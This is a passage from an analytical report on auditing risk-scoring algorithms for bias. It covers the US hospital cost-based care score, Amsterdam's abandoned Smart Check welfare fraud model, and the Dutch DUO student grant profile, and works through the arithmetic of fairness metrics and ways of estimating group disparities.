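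*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns part of this approach into a statistical test. An auditor names one or more acceptable outcomes and one quantity the model should not predict, such as race. The model passes if it predicts every acceptable outcome significantly better than the forbidden quantity. If it fails, developers should re-examine the task instead of adjusting the model until a metric improves. But the hospital score would probably pass if the auditor listed high cost as acceptable and race as forbidden, because it predicted cost well and gave the two groups similar scores on average. The auditor would catch the fault only if they already suspected that cost was the problem.

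Enforcing fairness on the wrong label doesn't solve the problem either. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers used data from the Obermeyer study to build a similar cost-based score and enforced fairness on cost. Unfairness remained in other measures of health, but it largely disappeared when the researchers treated cost and those other measures as imperfect signs of underlying health, which isn't observed directly.

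Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-analyzed the commercial score in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, using synthetic records that the original team released in place of private patient data. They converted the score into a predicted number of illnesses. The average prediction, 1.35, almost matched the actual average of 1.36. But when they grouped patients by the features that predict illness, the score underestimated the number of illnesses in the sickest group (about a third of the records) by 0.78 per patient and overestimated it in the healthier groups.

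The score disadvantaged Black patients in two ways. They were more likely to be in the sickest group, which contained 49% of their records and 33% of white patients' records. Within that group, the score underestimated their illnesses by 0.61 more than it did for white patients. Modenesi and colleagues then trained one model on cost and another on illness. The cost model overestimated women's illnesses relative to men's by 0.73 per patient, a gap that an audit by race alone would have missed. The illness model had no such gap between women and men, and only a small overall gap between Black and white patients. Changing the outcome a model predicts can therefore fix disparities that nobody was looking for. These figures come from synthetic records, so the gaps among real patients may differ. Modenesi and colleagues also warn that their audit can't detect bias in the outcome it uses, and that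 it worked here only because a better outcome was available.

### What the developer and regulators did

After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, the developer repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a trial, and in 2019 they were still working towards a version for general release.

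The study didn't name the product, but New York's financial and health regulators identified it that October as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes their demand that the company show the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. That was true, but the criticism was that the model predicted cost instead of illness. The company also said that doctors' knowledge of their patients mattered most in choosing whom to enrol, but the study had found that doctors corrected little of the bias.

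In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services prohibited discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the term covers paper flowcharts as well as software, and includes tools that determine eligibility for care. Health-care providers must also make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This duty took effect in May 2025, though the American College of Radiology reported that the department's plans for enforcement had become less clear. A court has since struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left its other requirements intact, according to Hylant's *Key Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Provisions Permanently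 Vacated Following Court Rulings* (2026).

The duty to search poorly fits the fault in this case. It would cover the hospital score only because the inputs included age and sex. A similar score without them would be exempt from the search but still subject to the general ban. The duty does cover tools that use race to correct an error. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes an algorithm that underestimated Black participants' risk when it excluded race, in a setting where under-reporting of family medical history differed by race. Adding race improved calibration and raised Black participants' share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%.

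Another federal rule requires developers of certified health software to disclose how they developed, trained and validated their predictive tools, in what officials call a "model card". If the card included the training label, a hospital could see at once that a score predicted cost. The government has since proposed to drop the requirement, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

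## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

Amsterdam's welfare department used a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The department chose a type of model that people can interpret, tested it for bias before using it and invited outsiders to review it. The city abandoned Smart Check in 2023, after a live trial in which the model showed the opposite of a bias that the city thought it had removed.

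Amsterdam gave journalists the code and ran the journalists' tests on its private records, so outsiders know in unusual detail what went wrong. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the tests, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project.

### How Smart Check worked

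Dutch officials had reason to be careful because the national government had, over six years, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of cheating the childcare benefits system. Most of them were migrants or the children of migrants. The government had used risk profiles that an algorithm helped create, and the scandal brought it down in 2021.

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The city predicted that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

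Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. None of the inputs was a protected attribute, and the city also tried to leave out proxies such as postcodes. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms, one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third made the final decision.

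*The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, notes that the city chose an "explainable boosting machine" over more opaque alternatives. This kind of model learns a separate curve for each input. To score an applicant, it adds up the curves' values for that applicant's inputs and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The formula is log(r / (1 − r)) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅), where r is the risk score, b is a constant, each x is an input and each f is that input's curve. (Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs.) Anyone can plot the curves and see, for example, how much a fourth address adds to the total. Because the curves are the model itself, they explain its scores exactly, unlike LIME's approximations.

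The training data, drawn from about 3,400 past investigations, had two problems. The labels recorded city employees' conclusions, and the city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The cases were also unusual, because more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

### Four metrics, one set of flags

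Lighthouse Reports published figures on how the original model treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality. The last two rows below are derived from the others.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share flagged) | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Implied base rate | about 47% | about 60% |
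| Implied true positive rate | about 44% | about 59% |

The false positive share is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group, including those whose applications deserved investigation. The true positive rate is the share of applications deserving investigation that the model flags.

The model was harder on Dutch applicants as measured by the false discovery rate, since a flag on a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake, but it was harder on everyone else as measured by the selection rate, the false positive share and the false positive rate. The 33.33% and the 43.88% were both correct figures about the same flags, so a city official could have used the first to defend the model and a critic could have used the second to attack it.

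The city decided to equalise the false positive share because investigations harm people who have done nothing wrong, and officials wanted groups to bear that harm equally. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it mainly concerned efficiency.

Equalizing the false positive share puts a heavier burden on innocent people in the group with the higher base rate, which the metric's name does not make clear. The share is the proportion of all a group's members who are wrongly flagged. If p is the group's base rate, the share equals (1 − p) times the false positive rate, because only the 1 − p who deserve no investigation can be wrongly flagged. If the city had brought both groups to a false positive share of 15%, then with the base rates above, the model would still have flagged 28% of blameless Dutch applicants and 37% of blameless non-Dutch ones.

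### Why the metrics cannot all be equal

The conflict comes from simple arithmetic. Take a group of n applicants with base rate p. Write TPR for the true positive rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FDR for the false discovery rate. The model correctly flags TPR × p × n people and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × n. Dividing the wrong flags by the right ones gives

FDR / (1 − FDR) = FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p)

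which rearranges to

FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × TPR.

The Amsterdam figures fit the formula. For Dutch applicants, the false positive share divided by the false positive rate is 13.70 / 25.86, or 0.53, so p is 47%. The model correctly flagged 34.58 − 13.70 = 20.88 of every 100 Dutch applicants, which is 44% of the 47 who should have been flagged. The formula then gives a false positive rate of 0.887 × 0.656 × 0.444, or about 26%. The same steps for non-Dutch applicants give 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592, or about 44%.

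Suppose engineers made the false discovery rate and the true positive rate the same for both groups. The factor p / (1 − p) would still be 0.89 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants, so the false positive rate would be 1.67 times as high for the non-Dutch group. The engineers could not change that factor by changing the model, because it is a property of the applicants.

If two groups have different base rates, and a model flags some people correctly and others wrongly, its false discovery rates, true positive rates and false positive rates cannot all be equal across the groups. They can all be equal if the base rates are the same, or if the model never flags anyone wrongly, since its false discovery and false positive rates are then zero in both groups.

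In *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, Leben (2020) credits Alexandra Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues with showing that a model cannot satisfy every fairness metric. Chouldechova's result covers yes-or-no classifications like Amsterdam's, while Kleinberg and colleagues' concerns calibrated scores. Both results came from the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in Florida.

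When base rates differ, the theorem rules out equality on every metric at once, but gaps can still shrink together. People often overstate this result. Lighthouse Reports, for example, writes that reducing bias by one definition will in that case "always" increase it by another. If better data halved Smart Check's wrong flags and missed cases in each group while base rates stayed the same, the gap in selection rates would fall from 18.5 percentage points to 15.6, in false discovery rates from 6.3 to 1.1, in false positive shares from 4.0 to 2.0, and in false positive rates from 18.0 to 9.0.

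The trade-off does arise when engineers redistribute a model's mistakes without giving it better information. If the city had required a higher score to flag non-Dutch applicants, it would have flagged fewer of them, both correctly and incorrectly, which would have narrowed three of the four gaps. But the people still flagged would have been those with the highest scores, so their false discovery rate, already the lower of the two, would probably have fallen further, widening the fourth gap.

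### Which metric should count

Leben tries to settle such conflicts with principles from moral philosophy. Under one approach, designers are responsible only for what they intend. This supports metrics based on the people flagged, such as the false discovery rate, and treats unequal error rates among innocent people as a side effect. Another approach judges a system by whom it makes worse off. The auditing toolkit Aequitas follows this approach and recommends comparing false positive rates when a system punishes people, which would have suited Amsterdam better than the metric it chose. Leben objects that this rule ignores how false negatives affect everyone else. A more lenient libertarian standard lets a model reproduce existing inequality but not enlarge it. Smart Check failed even that standard, since the false positive rates differed by 18 percentage points and the base rates by 13.

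The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that nearly all these metrics are poor guides to fairness. He imagined people in two rooms, each holding a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above half, which can't be unfair to anybody. But suppose room A has 12 coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 with a 12.5% chance, while room B has 10 coins at 60% and 10 at 40%. On average half the coins in each room land heads, yet among coins that land tails, the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for 30% in room A and 40% in room B. Its false discovery rates also differ. The example leaves only calibration by group as a possible requirement of fairness. In *People Are Not Coins* (2022), Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi reply that the example doesn't apply to ordinary predictions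 about people, because a coin's label describes that coin, whereas a person's risk score comes from the records of other people who resemble them. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that error rates matter because they bear on how to act, not only on what to believe. Hedden's example is a good reason not to treat every gap as proof of unfairness, but it does little to defend Amsterdam's model, because the city couldn't know an applicant's true chance of error and the labels it had were doubtful.

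Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, that under Dutch law selecting someone for a check counts as a disadvantage even if no sanction follows. On that view, the selection rate also matters in its own right, because even people who did make a mistake on the form are worse off when their group gets more scrutiny. The city could still defend a difference in selection rates as a necessary and proportionate way to reach a legitimate goal, but a court would have to weigh that defence, and a metric cannot settle it.

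In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, a blog post about the Amsterdam case, the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that he would not expect every measure of disparity to reach zero. He would assign a value to each good and bad outcome, choose the option that produces the most value compared with the existing procedure, and perhaps compensate people whom the system misclassifies. An advantage of this approach is that it measures whether the model helps anyone. But somebody still has to decide how many pointless home visits one correct finding is worth, and even a good total does not show who receives the visits.

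### The repair that worked in testing

The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

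The team expected the city to cancel the project if they couldn't fix this, so they reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others when the model learns. Suppose the records contain 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them labelled that way. Engineers could count each labelled Western case 1.25 times and each labelled non-Western case 0.83 times, and do the reverse for unlabelled cases. After weighting, half of each group would have the label, and the model would be less likely to treat an input as suspicious merely because it is correlated with non-Western nationality. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in these directions.

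This worked by the city's own criteria. Applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities now had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, said the project could continue "because it was fair".

Other measures got worse after the reweighting. The gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, and full-time parents, whom the original model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse by comparison. No theorem requires a model to treat parents worse when it treats migrants better, although Lighthouse Reports calls that kind of trade-off between groups unavoidable. The worse treatment of parents was a side effect of this particular repair, and the city could have looked for another one if it had known.

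The city didn't know the model was harming parents because its bias analysis never looked at whether applicants had children, as a spokesperson later confirmed. Parenthood is not among the grounds that Weerts lists from the main Dutch equal treatment act, which include sex, nationality and marital status. The journalists found the problem by asking the city to run the same fairness metrics for parents, a group its list had left out.

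Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned it that correcting the model's average for migrants would not protect migrant women, and that correcting it for migrant women would still not protect those in particular postcodes. The results that the city shared with the journalists compared groups by one attribute at a time, so they can't show whether the model was unfair to these smaller groups.

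### What went wrong in the pilot

In mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers would have, although the aim had been to flag fewer, and it was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The nationality gap had also reversed, so Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot.

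The model probably flagged too many applications because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, while far fewer new applications probably did. A hypothetical model might catch half of the applications that deserve investigation and wrongly flag 30% of the rest. If half of all applications deserved investigation, 37.5% of its flags would be wrong, compared with 89% if only 7% did. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

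A low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction, and nobody has established the cause. The reweighting may have corrected for a pattern that existed only in the training data, which covered people the city had already chosen to investigate. If nationality was related to errors differently among them than among ordinary applicants, the weights would have overcorrected. But the first model had also shown bias against migrants when the city tried it on recent applications, and the reweighted model had looked fair in testing, so this explanation is incomplete unless the applicants of 2023 differed from earlier ones.

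Weerts explains that such repairs are generally fragile because a method that only minimises the gap in error rates ignores its cause. The gap can arise because the model predicts badly for one group, because the groups have different base rates, or because the labels are wrong.

The labels could also have affected the pilot's results. The pilot produced more mistaken flags for women and Dutch nationals, the same pattern the city had found in its caseworkers' decisions. This may be a coincidence, but city employees decided which of the model's flags were mistaken. If they confirmed doubtful flags more readily for some groups than for others, some of the measured bias would come from their decisions.

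Chance is another possible explanation, at least for the gap between women and men. If the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 18 more women than men wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the difference would be about 35 people, and chance would produce one at least that large only about one time in 30. The reversal is therefore a good reason to distrust the repair, but weaker evidence that Smart Check would have kept disadvantaging women.

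The journalists couldn't fully check the published data, because European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. Instead, the city ran their code and gave them the totals. They saw no sign of tampering, and the totals largely agreed with internal reports. But the city couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some figures for the reweighted model differ from those in the city's own bias report by more than rounding would explain. Accounts of the pilot also conflict. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, leaving the city with nothing to compare it with.

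The false positive rate is especially hard to calculate because an auditor must know how many unflagged applications were fine, and cities rarely investigate people who look innocent. Weerts notes that when only people who have already been checked have labels, nobody can reliably estimate this rate, or the share of real cases that a model misses, without further assumptions. The false positive share and the false discovery rate don't have this problem because they require checking only the people the model flagged. The 26% and 44% in the table, and the base rates that follow from them, are therefore less certain than the other figures, but they are good enough to illustrate the arithmetic.

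### What the reviewers objected to

Smart Check received far more human review than most models do. The city assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights. The Amsterdam Personal Data Commission, the consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer all approved the project. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that a model trained on past investigations would learn the mistakes in them. The bias tests could partly address this danger.

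The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. City employees first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop some that might introduce bias, such as age. But they remained opposed, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They argued that running every applicant through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. The city went ahead anyway, and Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, has since credited the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use.

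De Zwart had a similar objection. He thought the city had used every tool that responsible AI experts recommend on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea", because past data can't legitimately determine which citizens to suspect. De Koning thought the Participation Council would not have approved any version, since its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal.

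The critics were right that the model might discriminate, and Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, said afterwards that this had been one of their reasons for opposing the pilot. That doesn't show that their judgment was a better test of models than the metrics were. People who oppose all such systems will be right whenever one fails, and these critics did not predict which groups the pilot would disadvantage. Their better argument was about proportion and rights, and it would have applied even if the pilot had produced equal numbers for every group. They needed only a description of the plan to make that argument, like the focus groups in the mulching satire. The bodies that approved the project had much more technical information.

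Elected politicians had little chance to make that judgement. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, learned of the project only in March 2023, when it had been under way for years. She felt the city was informing the council rather than asking it to decide. Several of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed in and around Dutch government said they should not be the ones to weigh a model's benefits against its unequal effects, though in practice they sometimes are.

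### What the readable model revealed

Because the model was interpretable, reviewers could check that it didn't use nationality, and the journalists could create an imaginary applicant and see how each detail affected the score. This can reveal an input that shouldn't be used, or a relationship between an input and the score that makes no sense.

The curves could not show the bias against migrants. A curve can show whether having more addresses raises the score, but the effect on migrants depends on how many of them have moved often, which the model does not contain. Reading the curves might have led someone to suspect the housing inputs, but to confirm the suspicion they would have had to compare flags across groups, which is how both the city and the journalists found the problem. Some professionals Weerts interviewed combine the two methods and test whether a particular input causes large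 differences in risk scores.

The city and the journalists had every version of the model and could see exactly how each one calculated its scores, but they could not say why the bias had changed direction. As with the hospital score, the cause probably lay outside the model, in this case in the labels, the applicants or chance.

### Back to the caseworkers

Unusually, the city also applied its bias test to its own caseworkers. They wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others. The original model showed more bias overall against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers did. After reweighting, the model looked fairer than the caseworkers until the pilot.

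Stopping the pilot returned the decisions to caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this hard to accept, because many of de Zwart's criticisms of the model also apply to caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. A reasonable answer is that the city was asking residents to accept a new system on the promise that it would be better, and the pilot gave no sign that it was. That justifies stopping Smart Check, but not leaving the old process as it was. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated, and said her group had always told the city so.

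Complaints would not have revealed the pattern, because a person whom the city investigates for no good reason cannot know how often it does the same to others. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council after the pilot, Groot Wassink reported 301 complaints in three years about how welfare department staff had treated people. Since 2020, only four complaints had been registered under a description containing the word "discrimination".

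In the same letter, Groot Wassink wrote that the city cannot prevent bias, because every human being has it. A second employee already checks each decision. The city also planned to add random checks to the ones staff start on suspicion, to see whether bias plays a part. Random checks would have helped Smart Check too, by showing how often ordinary applicants in each group make mistakes and how many of those mistakes the model missed. Weerts's interviewees explain that agencies seldom do random checks because errors can be so rare that the sample has to be very large, and because inspectors see little point in checking people who are almost certainly innocent.

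## Dutch student grant checks and the missing records of ethnicity

Amsterdam could measure how its model treated migrants because it had applicants' nationality on file, but DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, held no data on students' migration background. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk profile to help choose which students to check for grant misuse. It scored more than 350,000 students before anyone measured how the profile treated those from migrant families.

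### A score made from three facts

The grant was for students who lived away from their parents, and some students claimed it while living at home. DUO scored recipients on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' address. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula:

risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

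R₁ depends on education, from 0.8 for university to 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational training. R₂ comes from a table of ages and distances, and is highest for young students who live close to their parents. R₃ adds as many as 30 points for certain discrepancies in age records. A score of 60 or more means high risk. For example, a 19-year-old living 5 to 10 kilometres from home has an R₂ of 65 and an R₃ of zero. That student scores 78 in the lowest levels of vocational training, which is high risk, but only 52 at university.

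DUO employees then worked down the list in order of score and chose by hand whom to check, usually with a home visit. The list also showed each student's name, address and date of birth.

DUO commissioned an audit from Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias. The foundation's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) traces the criteria to workshops in 2010, where officials relied mostly on experience and common sense. The criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court rulings. In 2019, after the childcare benefits scandal, DUO checked whether the profile discriminated directly and concluded that it didn't, but it apparently never asked whether the three criteria acted as proxies.

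### How the disparity came to light

An email gave one of the early clues. DUO had accused a student of fraud in a message that also went to 29 others, most of them from ethnic minorities, according to Dutch News' *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023). The student's lawyer argued in court that the list of recipients revealed ethnic profiling. Lawyers in two cases from 2021 and 2022 took their concerns directly to DUO, and one student filed a discrimination complaint. (Algorithm Audit found no sign that lawyers or anyone else had warned DUO about its criteria, so the two accounts conflict.)

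In June 2023 journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had defended in such cases had a migration background. According to the education minister's letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science, 2023), DUO first responded that its algorithm did not use ethnicity or nationality. This was true, but it did not explain why so many of the students had a migration background.

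DUO's formula was short, exact and public, but nothing in it indicated ethnicity as plainly as the word "Woman" indicates gender in Madsen and colleagues' résumé example. A reader who knew that vocational students more often come from migrant families could have suspected a problem, but would have needed a count of the students affected to know how large it was.

### Measuring the gap with national statistics

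In its first report, Algorithm Audit could not determine whether the process was biased against students with a migration background. It considered using figures for whole postcode areas but judged the method unsound. The consulting firm PwC did use postcode figures, but could not establish with certainty that DUO had treated equal cases equally.

Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, has data on where residents and their parents were born. It linked this data to DUO's records and in May 2024 returned counts for 1,401 groups of students. One such group might be the students in one type of education whom DUO had selected for a check. The office rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld groups of fewer than ten people. Nobody at DUO or Algorithm Audit needed to see any individual student's background.

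Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports the results. The table compares students of Dutch origin with students who have a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe.

| Relative likelihood, non-European background versus Dutch origin | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk score | 2.0 times | 0.9 times |
| Selection for a check | 6.2 times | 3.6 times |
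| Selection, among high-risk students only | 5.5 times | 3.6 times |
| Selection, among low-risk students only | 1.8 times | 4.2 times |

In 2014, 63% of students in the lowest levels of vocational training had a non-European background, compared with 13% at university. Students with a non-European background also more often lived near their parents. But they were also older on average, and the profile gave older students lower scores. Deleting age, which European law protects in some settings, would therefore probably have widened the gap between them and other students.

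The 2019 figure of 0.9 combines two groups that the profile treated very differently, so it would falsely reassure an auditor who compared only high-risk scores. Many students born outside Europe had parents with no known address, so the profile couldn't calculate a distance and put them in an "unknown" category. Children of non-European migrants, however, were overrepresented among high-risk students. Among students with a known risk category in 2019, about 48% of those with a non-European background were high risk, compared with 34% of other students.

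Human selection made the disparity much worse. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice by individual officials, but it didn't investigate the cause. Some of the work instructions could have contributed, such as those to exclude student houses from home visits and to look for students registered with relatives.

Students with a non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely in 2014 to receive a visit that found no misuse. This ratio compares false positive shares, the metric that Amsterdam chose. However, the false discovery rate, which is the share of visits that found no misuse, was higher for other students. Students with a non-European background received 86.3% of the 1,240 visits that found misuse in 2014 and 45.5% of the 1,570 that found none. So about 40% of visits to these students found no misuse, compared with 83% of visits to others.

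Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of confirmed cases in this group mostly to excessive checking. Checking a group more often produces more cases, but it doesn't by itself raise the share of visits that find one. The difference in that share could reflect real misuse, better-chosen visits or inspectors who judged some students more harshly. Algorithm Audit couldn't test the inspectors' judgements. DUO had checked 387 students at random in 2014, but only about 14 had misused the grant, too few to compare groups.

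### What the government acknowledged and paid

The education minister apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024, before the national statistics were available. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) notes that the evidence until then was based on surnames and estimates. According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority later ruled that DUO had broken privacy law by distinguishing between students without an objective justification.

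In November 2024 the government decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand from these checks since 2012, because DUO had obtained the underlying information unlawfully. Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025) puts the cost at €61 million, of which €47 million goes back to about 10,000 students and €14 million pays for running the scheme. The government also planned to pay €2,000 in damages to each student who had received a fine, according to the parliamentary motion *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (Boomsma, 2026).

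### Guessing group membership from names and addresses

Many organisations can't ask a national statistics office to link their records. They can still estimate a disparity from people's names or where they live, but the estimate depends heavily on an assumption they can't check.

Suppose two districts have 1,000 people each. Group A makes up 70% of the first and 30% of the second, and everyone else belongs to group B. A model flags 20% of people in the first district and 10% in the second. The auditor knows these figures but not which group each person belongs to.

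| Method | Flag rate, A | Flag rate, B | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume flags ignore group within each district | 17% | 13% | 4 points |
| Assign everyone to the district's majority group | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Use the totals alone | 0% to 30% | 0% to 30% | −30 to +30 points |

If both groups are flagged at the same rate within each district, group A has 140 flagged people in the first district and 30 in the second, or 170 out of 1,000. Assigning everyone to their district's majority group misclassifies 300 people in each district and makes the gap between the groups' flag rates look two and a half times as large. Without any assumption about how flags are split between the groups, all 300 flagged people could belong to A or all to B.

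In general, if a share a of a district belongs to group A and the model flags a share f, the share that is both in A and flagged lies between max(0, a + f − 1) and min(a, f). Nathan Kallus, Xiaojie Mao and Angela Zhou derived the tightest possible bounds of this kind for common fairness metrics when one dataset contains the decisions and another links the proxies to group membership. The bounds narrow as the proxies become more informative. If the districts were 95% and 5% group A, with the same flag rates, the gap would lie between 0 and 20 points. The auditor could then rule out a disadvantage for B but could not tell whether A's disadvantage was trivial or severe.

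A common refinement in the United States combines surnames with addresses. Suppose 75% of people with a certain surname belong to A, odds of 3 to 1, and members of B are twice as likely as members of A to live in a certain neighbourhood. Someone with that surname who lives there then has odds of 3 to 2, or a 60% chance, of belonging to A. This assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. An auditor can assign each person to the more likely group, which risks the same distortion as the majority rule, or count this person as 0.6 of a member of A. Counting by probability gives the right disparity only if decisions are unrelated to group among people with the same surname and address.

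That assumption is safe for DUO's profile because, apart from the adjustment for age records, the profile gave the same score to everyone with the same education, age band and distance band. A table showing how many students in each combination of these have a migration background is therefore almost enough to measure the profile's disparity.

The same reasoning fails for the employees' choices. DUO selected about 3,200 students in 2014. If its employees had ignored background within each risk category, about 32% of those selected would have had a non-European background, but 63% did. Finer categories would have closed some of that gap, because employees were also more likely to select students who lived very near their parents. But surnames can influence people directly. Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with 'non-Dutch' names targeted* reports that the ministry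 admitted students with a "traditionally non-Dutch-sounding surname" were more likely to receive visits. Researchers who use surnames to impute background therefore can't assume that the employees ignored those surnames.

### Searching for badly treated clusters

Holstege and colleagues tried a different method to look for groups that fare badly without naming them first. It starts with all students in one cluster. At each step, it splits the cluster in which treatment varies most into two sets of similar students. It keeps the split if both sets are large enough and at least one has an average on the metric no lower than the original cluster's. The metric here was the share of students with a high-risk score.

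A search like this will always find some cluster that looks badly treated, even if the differences are due to chance. Holstege and colleagues therefore used 80% of the data to find the clusters and the other 20% to test them, and they set a stricter threshold because they ran several tests. Their simulations showed that without these precautions the method often detects bias where none exists.

For 2014 the search produced three clusters:

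| | Share of students | High risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1: university students, mostly far from home | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| Cluster 2: mostly students in higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| Cluster 3: mostly vocational students near home | 16% | 50% | 41% |

The worst-treated cluster also had the largest share of students with a non-European background, so the search gave a useful clue. But it used only the three characteristics that determined the scores, so it mostly reproduced DUO's formula. The figures on background, in the last column, come from Statistics Netherlands. Without them, an auditor would have learned only that the profile gave high scores to vocational students living near their parents, as DUO intended. Students with a non-European background were a minority in cluster 3.

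The result could still have raised the useful question of whether those students deserved more suspicion. DUO's random checks in 2014 and 2017 gave some support for using distance, none for age and inconsistent support for education. An auditor could therefore have challenged the profile without data on ethnicity. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) also counts vocational students among those the profile harmed, although lists of protected attributes rarely include education type.

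The search relies on unfair treatment falling on people who resemble each other in the recorded data. Suppose two students have identical records, and an employee visits one of them because of that student's surname. If the data omit surnames, the search puts both students in the same cluster and can't detect the reason for the visit. It might therefore have missed much of the bias introduced when employees selected students by hand. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts, since a cluster can't establish unlawful discrimination.

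### Whether to collect sensitive data

In *Beyond Fairness Metrics*, Chen, Storchan and Kurshan (2021) consider demographic data necessary for auditing and correcting bias. They point out that estimates of discrimination have fundamental limits when nobody knows who belongs to the affected group. The DUO case strongly supports their view, since the lack of ethnicity data protected the profile from scrutiny without helping the students.

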